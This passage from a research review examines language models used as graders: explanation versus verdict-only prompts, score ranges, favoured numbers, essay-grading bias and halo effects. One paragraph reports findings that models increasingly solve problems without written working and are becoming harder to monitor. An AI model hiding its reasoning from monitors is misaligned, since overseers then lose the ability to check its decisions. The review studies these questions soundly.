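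In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the grader has to make finer distinctions.

The standard prompt calls for an explanation and then a verdict. Feng and colleagues repeated the test on 13 models with a prompt that called for only the verdict. The table shows the percentage of pairs with inconsistent verdicts for six of those models (lower is better).

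| Grader | Easy, explanation first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

Without the explanation, ten of the 13 graders became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. DeepSeek-V3 improved by almost 12 points, while Qwen3-30B got worse by more than 23.

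Feng and colleagues' figures fit poorly with their suggestion that weaker models need the explanation and top models can do without it. With explanations, Qwen3-30B, their example of a weaker model, graded the hard set more consistently than DeepSeek-V3, their example of a top one. GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent graders on that set, and it improved when it stopped explaining. These results can't be used to predict how explaining would affect a new model.

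They also checked whether scores given to answers one at a time agreed with the verdicts on pairs. They call this agreement "alignment", but it involves no human judgements. Dropping the explanation lowered agreement for nine of the 13 models on the easy set and raised it for nine of 13 on the hard set. Explaining a choice between two nearly equal answers may lead a model to give weight to a small difference that it would ignore when scoring each answer alone, though Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

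Having the model write one rubric per question in advance and apply it to every pair helped more, reducing inconsistent verdicts on the hard set by 16.1%. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b also helped, but less.

SAGE also found that asking Qwen3-30B for an explanation reduced inconsistency on the hard set more than a debate among copies of the model did. Inconsistency was 64.9% when the model working alone gave only a verdict, 51.8% with debate, and 41.3% when the model working alone also gave an explanation. Debate therefore looks helpful only when compared with the verdict-only prompt, and it takes more computation than asking for an explanation.

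### What a justification adds after built-in reasoning

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering under either SAGE prompt, so their results roughly show what asking for an explanation adds to that reasoning. On the easy set, asking for one reduced inconsistent verdicts by 1.0 point for Gemini and 2.7 points for DeepSeek-R1. On the hard set, Gemini did 0.6 points worse and DeepSeek-R1 did 1.7 points better. Ten repeat runs of two Qwen graders had standard deviations below 0.3 points, so the larger of these changes are probably more than noise between runs. Even these are small compared with the effects on Llama or DeepSeek-V3.

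The DeepSeek-R1 results in *Rethinking LLM Judges* suggest that a request has a bigger effect when it tells the model what to examine. Asking a reasoning model to "explain your score" may add little, but asking it to check each step against the reference may change what it reasons about. If so, the effect comes from the instruction, and the visible justification could be dropped to save tokens.

A direct test would run the same reasoning model with its reasoning on and off, and in each mode ask for no justification, a justification after the score, or one before it. It would also compare two prompts with the same step-by-step checking instructions, only one of which asks for the results in writing. In the 2026 experiments, Lee and colleagues switched the built-in reasoning on and off, and *Rethinking LLM Judges* varied the requested reasoning, but neither combined the two in the way needed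 to separate their effects on scores. Until someone does, users of current reasoning models have little reason to expect much from just asking for a justification.

### Whether the justification produces the score

A close match between a written justification and a score doesn't prove that the justification determined the score. When a model has built-in reasoning, that reasoning can produce both, so they will agree even if the score would have been the same without the justification. A student who appeals a grade will still assume that the written reasons determined it.

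Editing the justification can separate these possibilities. Suppose a grader writes that a physics answer uses the right method but gives the wrong unit, and scores it 65. The tester changes the sentence to say that the unit is correct, leaves the student's answer alone, and has the model continue from the edited text to a new score. A control version rewords the original sentence without changing its meaning, since any edit might disturb the score a little. The effect of the reason is then

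$$\Delta = E[s \mid x, r_{\text{edited}}] - E[s \mid x, r_{\text{reworded}}]$$

averaged over many texts and several runs of each. If the edited version averages 74 and the reworded one 65, the statement about the unit was worth nine points. If both average 65, the model took its score from somewhere else.

A large effect means that the reasons affect the score, but also that the grader will base its score on a false statement in its own justification instead of checking the student's answer. If the score doesn't change, the grader may have detected the false statement. Testers should therefore include edits that correct a mistake in the justification as well as edits that introduce one.

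None of the grading experiments described so far edited individual reasons in this way, but two come close. In Chen, Chu and Nakayama's test, GPT-4 graded more harshly when the reasons came first. In TRACT, a partly trained grader had a larger error when it was given its own justifications instead of GPT-4's. The grader and the graded texts were the same in both conditions, so the justification must have influenced the score. Neither experiment used a model with built-in reasoning, and TRACT trained its grader to rely on justifications.

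The edit is harder to do with reasoning models. The tester has to keep the hidden reasoning fixed while changing the justification, and many commercial services don't allow this. Pasting the edited justification into a new prompt is a poor substitute, because it tests whether the model relies on a justification it didn't write.

An easier test is to edit the student's answer and have the model grade it again. If the model's justification attributes a ten-point deduction to a wrong unit, correcting the unit should raise the score by about ten points. If the score rises by only two, the stated reason doesn't explain the deduction, however the model arrived at the score. This test doesn't require access to the model's reasoning, and a school could run it on a few dozen exam scripts.

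Even complete access to the written reasoning may not be enough with the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, including their need to write out their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

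AISI tested problem-solving, not grading, but a model that can solve such a problem without writing out its reasoning can presumably find some errors in a proof the same way. Asking only for a score may then reduce such a model's grading accuracy less than it reduced that of earlier models. It also becomes harder to tell whether a justification contains the reasoning behind the score or a plausible account of a decision the model reached without writing anything down.

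## Changing only the numerical range

Every prompt that requests a numerical score needs a range, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 100, even if it doesn't ask for reasons or describe what the scores mean. Language models don't always treat 4 out of 5 as equal to 80 out of 100, though people tend to assume the two are the same and choose a range out of habit. The differences are much smaller between common ranges than between unusual ones.

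### Thirteen ranges for the same answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen ranges and changed nothing else in the prompt. (This is not the team behind BIGGEN-Bench.) The prompt told the model to evaluate correctness, completeness and quality, and to return one number with no explanation. Some ranges were ordinary, such as 0 to 10, and others were deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. To compare them, the researchers converted each score *s* to a scale of 0 to 100, with the 0-to-5 scores as the baseline:

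$$s_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The main test used 2,284 answers from six benchmarks, all written by GPT-5-mini itself. Across the twelve ranges other than the baseline, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points from the baseline and 5.7% by more than 20. Moves of more than 10 points were most common with the range 0.74 to 1.48 (24.0% of scores) and least common with 0 to 10 (9.6%).

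Kim and colleagues added two more benchmarks and compared types of task. An average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on four benchmarks that need judgement, such as writing and open-ended chat, compared with 11.8% on four with checkable answers in maths, science and programming.

The two groups overlap, however. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, counts as a judgement task, but only 9.9% of its scores changed, fewer than on three of the four checkable benchmarks. Its answers averaged 97.4 on the 0-to-5 range, and scores near the maximum have little room to differ. IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, was the least stable benchmark, with 26.0% of its scores changing. The judgement there is probably in deciding how many points to deduct for a broken instruction.

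### Scores out of 100

Few people would grade from 0.74 to 1.48, but many use percentages. These are the results for 0 to 100 compared with 0 to 5:

| Benchmark | Task | Mean, 0 to 5 | Mean, 0 to 100 | Moved by more than 10 points (%) | Moved by more than 20 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Maths | 86.5 | 87.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| AIME | Competition maths | 70.7 | 71.0 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
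| GPQA Main | Science | 77.5 | 78.0 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 85.1 | 84.1 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat prompts | 97.4 | 93.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.2 | 82.5 | 24.2 | 12.6 |
| WildBench | Real users' requests | 85.3 | 83.4 | 17.2 | 4.7 |
| WritingBench | Writing | 89.9 | 85.9 | 14.1 | 3.8 |

On the six main benchmarks, 244 of the 2,284 scores (10.7%) moved by more than 10 points, 131 of them on IFEval. Rounding a score out of 100 to the nearest whole number out of 5 moves it by at most 10 points, so rounding alone can't explain these changes.

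The percentage scale made GPT-5-mini slightly harsher on all four judgement tasks, by between 0.7 and 4.1 points. One possible reason is that a small flaw costs either nothing or 20 points on a 0-to-5 scale, and the model usually chose nothing. On a percentage scale it can take off five. If so, the percentages may be the more accurate scores, but the study had no human scores to check them against. (The MATH-500 averages are uncertain in any case. Elsewhere the paper gives 97.8 and 97.7 for what appears to be the same comparison.)

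Some of these scores would probably have changed if GPT-5-mini had graded the answers again on the same range. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same group, did so with different prompts. On a repeat run, GPT-5-mini gave the same score only 73% to 83% of the time on four benchmarks with five-point scales, and 64% of the time on one with a ten-point scale. A one-point change on a scale of 1 to 5 becomes 25 points after conversion.

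The results for other ordinary ranges also suggest a lot of noise. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 9.6% for 0 to 10, 10.0% for 0 to 50, 10.7% for 0 to 100 and 10.2% for 0 to 1,000. Variation between runs would produce similar figures for these different ranges, especially since all four comparisons use the same 0-to-5 scores. So the 0-to-100 range itself probably moved fewer than 10.7% of scores by that much. The 4.1-point drop in the Arena-Hard average is harder to attribute to noise, because random changes in 500 scores would mostly cancel out.

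Changing the range made no difference to rankings. GPT-5-mini graded answers from eight models to MATH-500 and Arena-Hard on six of the ranges, and the models came out in the same order every time. This held even for 0.74 to 1.48, which lowered the average Arena-Hard score by 9.8 points. However, the range can affect whether a model meets a fixed threshold. On Arena-Hard, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 91.1 with a range of 0 to 5 and 89.5 with 0 to 100, so it would reach a target of 90 only with the 0 to 5 range.

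When Kim and colleagues gave the grading instructions in Korean and left the answers in English, about 14% of scores differed by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0–100 ranges, compared with 10.7% when the instructions were in English.

### Numbers that graders prefer

The range from 6.2 to 7.2 shows how a grader's habits can distort its scores. GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, while on the 0-to-5 range it gave 78.9% of them a 5. After conversion, these favourite scores are 20 points apart:

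$$100 \times \frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} = 80 \qquad\qquad 100 \times \frac{5 - 0}{5 - 0} = 100$$

The model may have assessed an answer the same way both times, but on the 6.2-to-7.2 range it gave a round number just below the maximum. Averaged over the six benchmarks, 81.5% of scores on this range differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-100 range. Only 16.0% did on the 6.0-to-7.0 range, which is equally wide but has a round number as its maximum.

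Such habits matter more when the range is narrow. A shortfall of 0.2 is 20% of a range one unit wide but only 0.2% of a range from 0 to 100. Widening the range from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–15.74 reduced the share of scores that moved, from 16.0% to 9.6%.

An awkward maximum doesn't always cause trouble. When the maximum was 2.04 or 4.07, GPT-5-mini gave that score more often than any other, and only about 12% of scores moved. But when the range was 3.7 to 4.7, it gave 4.6 most often. Kim and colleagues don't explain why the model readily gave 4.07 but stopped short of 4.7 and 7.2. Anyone who has to use an unusual range should therefore grade a batch of texts and count how often each score appears.

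Graders also use certain numbers disproportionately often on ordinary scales. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100, their scores clustered on numbers such as 70, 75, 80 and 90. *CBEval* (2024) found that a model grading 1,000 student essays gave multiples of 5 disproportionately often, and that 65 was the most common score in all of the paper's experiments. Using only multiples of 5 reduces the number of possible scores on a 0-to-100 scale from 101 to 21.

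This could affect the physics prompt at the beginning of this report, because its bands start at 40, 60 and 80. If a grader could score an answer anywhere from 78 to 82 and rounds to 80, the answer lands in the top band. Moving the edges to numbers graders choose less often, such as 58 and 78, might make borderline scores depend less on rounding, but none of these studies tested this.

Even with a rubric and a written justification, a model may still use only a few of the available scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. In one set of 15 answers, it gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem seems to be how it turned an analysis into a number.

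*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured which numbers models tend to give by asking them for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama and Prometheus tended to give numbers at the top of the range, and Gemma numbers at both ends. These tendencies changed considerably when the request included a description of the grading task, and for some models they also changed with the range. A correction based on measurements from one task may therefore be wrong for another.

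### Seventeen graders on one odd range

Kim and colleagues also compared seventeen graders, but only on the ranges 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48, using the science questions and the competition maths. Results varied widely between graders, as the seven in the table show. The second column gives the probability that a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half.

| Grader | Correct answer scored higher | Moved by more than 10 points (%) |
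|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1 |

Stronger models were usually more stable, and so were larger models within most families. In the Qwen3 family, however, 15.7% of scores moved for the 8-billion-parameter version and 21.0% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well but gave very different scores on the two ranges.

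The percentages for the weaker models may not hold on ordinary scales. A range from 0.74 to 1.48 is an extreme test, and the paper doesn't report how all seventeen graders behave on 0 to 100.

### Telling the grader what earns the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two ways to make GPT-5-mini use an odd range properly. One was to list the allowed scores, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other was to define the maximum as a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum as a completely incorrect one, and the scores in between as partly correct answers. The table shows the percentage of scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 range that differed by more than 10 points from the 0-to-5 scores. The last column shows how often the grader gave full marks when the prompt defined what full marks meant.

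| Benchmark | Range only | Allowed scores listed | Maximum defined | Full marks given, maximum defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME | 63.3 | 25.8 | 14.2 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Main | 83.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7 | 81.1 | 28.6 | 65.7 |
| IFEval | 92.9 | 83.4 | 54.3 | 37.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1 | 93.7 | 71.6 | 24.2 |

Defining the maximum worked much better than listing the scores. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini gave only 3.0% of answers a 7.2 even when the list included 7.2, so a lack of information about the allowed scores doesn't fully explain why it rarely gave that score.

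The definition of the maximum score was most effective in mathematics, where "fully correct" has a clear meaning. An answer to an open-ended chat prompt is rarely perfect, so a grader that applies the definition literally would be right to withhold full marks. The 71.6% on Arena-Hard may therefore have more to do with the definition than with the range. The 0-to-5 scores came from a prompt that didn't define the maximum, so the comparison changes both the range and the definition. Defining the maximum on both ranges would have been a fairer test.

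The fall from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500 shows that the new scores match the 0-to-5 scores, but it doesn't show that either set is correct. GPT-5-mini gave 5 out of 5 to more than three-quarters of all answers. If those scores were too high, the new scores that match them are too high as well.

Telling a grader when to give full marks could even inflate scores, because the instruction draws attention to the top score and gives a grader that overlooks a mistake an explicit reason to award it. The right answers are known for GPQA and AIME, so Kim and colleagues could have checked for this by counting how many wrong answers got full marks with and without the instruction. They report how well each grader separated right answers from wrong ones, but they don't break this down by range or remedy.

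The wording probably matters too. Most of the prompts in the companion study reserve the top score for work in which it is hard to find any flaw, and require a lower score for even a minor one. This instruction seems likely to make a grader harsher, though the study didn't test the prompts without it. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends defining the maximum differently, by giving the grader a reference answer that deserves full marks, as Yamauchi and colleagues did.

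### Agreement with people on three scales

Li and colleagues collected human scores, which Kim and colleagues' study lacks. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, 150 in all, and had twelve graduate students and six models score every item on three scales: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the different scales at least about a week apart. Fractions were allowed on every scale, so a 0-to-5 score could be as precise as a percentage.

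The table shows the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, ICC(A,1), between the average human score and the average score from the models.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
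| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chat) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on 0 to 5 and lowest on 0 to 10, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The exceptions were STS-B, where 0 to 100 did best, and MT-Bench, where 0 to 10 did best. The ranges ranked the same on normalised error for all 150 items, but the differences were smaller: 0.111 for 0 to 5, 0.115 for 0 to 100 and 0.122 for 0 to 10.

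The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is too small to rely on. The difference in ICC is 0.013. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but an ICC of about 0.85 from 150 items has a standard error of roughly 0.02. With 25 items and an ICC near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.15, so the MT-Bench exception could easily be chance. The better scale also varied by grader. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek agreed with people most on 0 to 5, Mistral agreed most on 0 to 100, and Llama and Gemini did about equally well on both.

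Five of the six models agreed with people least on the 0-to-10 scale, but a few students who used that scale differently when giving the human scores may have caused much of the drop. If so, the drop is a poor reason to avoid the scale for a model. All six models were compared with the same human scores, and the humans had changed scales too. The six men agreed with each other less on 0 to 10 (ICC 0.836) than on 0 to 5 (0.904), while agreement among the six women hardly changed (0.932 and 0.933). The models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088 between the two scales, and their agreement with the women by only 0.026. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0 to 10 than on either of the other scales.

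Li and colleagues repeated the test with Llama and Gemini at four temperatures and concluded that temperature made little difference. Yet Gemini's ICC on the 0-to-100 scale was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1. That 0.080 gap is larger than the overall gap between the best and worst scales. The 0-to-5 scale did beat the 0-to-10 scale in all eight combinations of model and temperature, but all eight used the same human scores.

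They also checked how consistent each model's scores were when only the scale changed. On moral decisions and toxic language, the average ICC across the three scales was about 0.95. On MT-Bench it was 0.740. Excluding Gemini, the other five models ranged from 0.479 for Mistral to 0.868 for Llama. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that scores change more on tasks that need judgement, but again there was no repeat run on the same scale to show how much of the change was noise.

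### Short scales against fine ones

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales did slightly better, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. Their models rated sentiment and toxicity on four ranges. After conversion to a scale of 1 to 7, the average error was 0.43 points for the 0 to 100 range and 0.44 for 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for 1 to 7 and 0.58 for −3 to 3.

Rounding may help explain why the two studies differ. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's models gave whole numbers on the two short scales, while each human score was an average of 10 or 15 ratings and often fell between whole numbers. Even an otherwise perfect grader would be off by about 0.25 points on average after rounding to the nearest whole number. Li and colleagues removed this disadvantage by allowing fractions. Whether the grader can give fractional scores therefore seems to matter more than whether the scale ends at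 5 or 100. For someone who needs a mark out of 5, allowing half points or averaging several runs may work as well as switching to percentages.

The range from −3 to 3 also produced toxicity scores that were 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because zero suggests "neutral", although on this scale it means moderate toxicity and a harmless sentence should get −3. In Kim and colleagues' test, a range from −5 to 5 changed scores little more than the ordinary ranges did. Negative numbers make intuitive sense as scores for bad answers but not as amounts of toxicity.

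### Ranges combined with rubrics and reasons

Neither of the two main studies shows whether the range still matters when the prompt describes each score band and requires a justification, as the full physics prompt does. Li and colleagues asked for numbers alone, and only their MT-Bench prompt divided the scale into bands, which had labels such as "Poor" and "Good" but no descriptions. Kim and colleagues also prohibited explanations, and they name rubric-guided grading as an open question. Described bands could plausibly make the range less important, because the grader can first choose a description, such as "correct method, minor errors", and then use the numbers assigned to it.

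Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity results give some support to this idea. Their figures imply that the average bias on the −3 to 3 scale was about 0.4 points with the minimal prompt and about 0.15 with the longest one, which described every score. The descriptions may not account for the whole difference, since that prompt differed in other ways too.

The companion study, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, comes closest to testing a full prompt. Its graders wrote their reasoning before the score, and one of its benchmarks, BIGGEN-Bench, has detailed rubrics. The researchers reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and converted the scores back. A grader that relied only on the descriptions would have given the same scores after conversion. The table shows the percentage of BIGGEN-Bench scores that matched exactly.

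| Grader | Same prompt repeated | Numbers reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 70.0 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0 | 84.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.8 | 80.0 | 0.8 |

The numbers still influenced GPT-4o-mini and Gemma despite full descriptions and written reasons. For GPT-5-mini, reversing the scale changed only slightly more scores than running the same prompt again. The repeat run is essential because Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally reliable when judged only by the reversed scores.

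Averaging a normal run with a reversed one improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases compared with a single run. But across 20 combinations of grader and benchmark, it had no consistent advantage over averaging two runs in the same direction.

Reversing a scale also goes against a very strong convention, so it is a harsher test than changing the range from 0–5 to 0–100. An experiment would settle the matter for percentage grading if it used the same human-scored texts and band descriptions with both ranges and ran each prompt at least twice.

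## Essay grading and score inflation

Switching between common numerical ranges moved average scores by only a few points out of 100, while switching graders can move them by more than 20. Essay grading shows this especially well because thousands of essays already have human scores. Many language models grade essays too harshly, contrary to the common assumption that they are too generous. None of the prompt wordings in these experiments reliably fixed either problem. Subtracting a grader's average error, measured on a few dozen human-graded essays, removes the overall bias but leaves most of the error in individual scores.

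Models often seem generous when they grade other models' answers, as in Girrbach and colleagues' test, but the evidence for essays is mixed. In a study covered by Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*, the average AI mark was nearly always higher than the human one. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that some models graded too generously and others too harshly.

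Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did. For *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three UK universities. The models' marks were slightly lower than the human marks overall, but they were 11.6 points higher for work that people had marked below 50 and 11.9 points lower for work that people had marked 70 or above.

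### The August 2026 audit

Sunkavalli set the audit's hypotheses and tests before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Each essay gets up to 200 points for each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are a rough standard. A second set contained 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay.

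Twelve models from four providers graded the Portuguese essays three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Eleven of them also graded the English essays, but Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through. The prompts included a rubric and asked only for scores. A limit of 100 tokens left no room for a justification before the scores, so the audit can't show whether one would have helped.

These are the results for seven of the graders on the Portuguese essays:

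| Grader | Mean shift from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same correlation with human scores, but their average scores for the same essays were 219 points apart. Only Llama 3.3 was too generous. On the English essays, all eleven graders gave lower scores than the human raters, by an average of 12% to 31% of the score range, while the two human raters differed by about 1%.

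Sunkavalli also reworded the rubric, which hardly changed the ranking of models by harshness in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five made some models harsher and others more generous, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

Upgrading a model had large effects too. Average scores fell by 133 points, or 13% of the scale, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. They had risen by 45 points in the previous upgrade, from 4 to 4.5. Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that upgraded its grader mid-year could therefore see a drop in standards that never happened. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually detect four of the five version changes in the audit, but the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. (The models ran on a cloud service, so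 changes to its software may have contributed.)

Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. One was that correcting for severity would change which graders agreed best with people, but the changes were no larger than chance would produce. The other was that upgrades would shift severity without affecting agreement, but agreement also changed in four of the five.

### Why averaging runs leaves the bias

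Repeated runs of the same grader agreed closely. Nine of the twelve graders reached a reliability of 0.80, by the formula in the first section, with a single run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best grader came no closer to a human rater's scores than the other human rater did.

The reason is that a grader's error has three parts. Write *b* for its average bias, $\sigma_d^2$ for the variance of its disagreements with people about particular essays, and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variance between runs. With *k* runs per essay, the average squared error is

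$$b^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

Averaging runs reduces only the last term, the variance between runs. After three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error) of 243 points. Its bias of 189 points accounts for 60% of the squared error. The variance between runs averaged 1,877 across the twelve graders. If Sonnet's was typical, unlimited further runs would remove only about 1% of its remaining squared error.

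### Subtracting the bias

Correcting the bias requires human scores. Suppose a teacher has graded five essays on the ENEM scale, and the model has graded them too:

| Essay | Human score | Model's score | Difference | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 440 | −40 | 600 |
| B | 600 | 360 | −240 | 520 |
| C | 640 | 600 | −40 | 760 |
| D | 720 | 480 | −240 | 640 |
| E | 880 | 640 | −240 | 800 |
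| Mean | 664 | 504 | −160 | 664 |

The mean bias is −160. Subtracting it adds 160 points to every score, including those of later essays that no person has graded. The RMSE falls from 188 to 98. (This flatters the correction, because the same five essays both set it and test it.)

The remaining errors still affect which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, the uncorrected model wrongly fails essays B and D. The corrected model passes D, but it still fails B and now passes A, which the teacher failed.

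In the audit, this correction reduced the graders' average RMSE on new essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-graded essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100. Thirty essays therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement that 100 did. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, which no constant can remove.

Simple theory predicts these diminishing returns. If *s* is the standard deviation of a grader's errors, estimating the bias from *n* essays leaves an RMSE of about

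$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With *s* at 159.5, this gives 167, 162 and 160 for the three sample sizes, the same as Sunkavalli's results.

The effect on pass decisions was also similar to the example. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so more than a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

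Corsi and colleagues confirmed the benefit on university assignments. They estimated the correction on 153 assignments and tested it on 608 others. Adding 3.9 points to Claude's marks reduced the mean absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71. They then stretched the marks to match the spread of the human marks, which raised the quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) further but increased the error to 7.58. Stretching moves marks away from the middle even when they were right, so it enlarges the model's mistakes along with the real differences between assignments.

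Subtracting the same amount from every score can't fix a grader that is too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. The Portuguese results seemed to show this pattern, with scores 62 points too high for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 too low for the strongest fifth. But some of the essays with the lowest human scores got them by bad luck, so even a perfect grader would seem generous to that group. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted English essays by one rater's score and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

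A prompt can also include human-graded essays as examples. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, gave GPT-5.1 a full rubric and tested it on 450 essays. Adding twelve graded examples, two for each score, raised its QWK with human scores from 0.57 to 0.72. With the examples, the model still gave the right score to only 8 of the 26 essays that deserved a 5 out of 6, up from 2 without them.

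### Halo between sub-scores

A teacher who is impressed by an essay may give it high marks for grammar, structure and argument without judging each one separately. This influence of an overall impression on every sub-score is called the halo effect. It matters most for feedback, because a student whose only weakness is structure may get much the same mark for everything.

Sub-scores would be correlated even without halo, since good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the competency, then measured the correlation between the prediction errors. By this measure, when models and people graded the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. An initial comparison had suggested more halo in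 the models than in trained people, but it used Portuguese essays for the models and English ones for the people.

Grading each competency in a separate call roughly halved the halo. In a test with 125 essays and six cheaper models, the median correlation dropped from 0.31 to 0.16, falling for five of the six models. This is probably because in a single call the model writes each sub-score after the previous ones, so a high mark for grammar can influence the mark for structure. Separate calls remove that influence, but the model still reads the whole essay each time, which may explain the remaining halo.

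Less correlated sub-scores aren't necessarily more accurate. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that asking about each criterion separately tended to improve agreement with people, but only a little.

Separate calls may not be enough if a model doesn't distinguish the criteria well internally. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) searched 25 small models for patterns of internal activity that correspond to qualities such as grammar and vocabulary. They took good answers from an English test, made one quality worse, and adjusted one pattern at a time while the model graded the result. When the grammar was bad, adjusting the grammar pattern changed the score only about 2% more than adjusting the vocabulary pattern did. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the graders that schools use may separate the criteria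 better.

### Naming the criteria or describing every score

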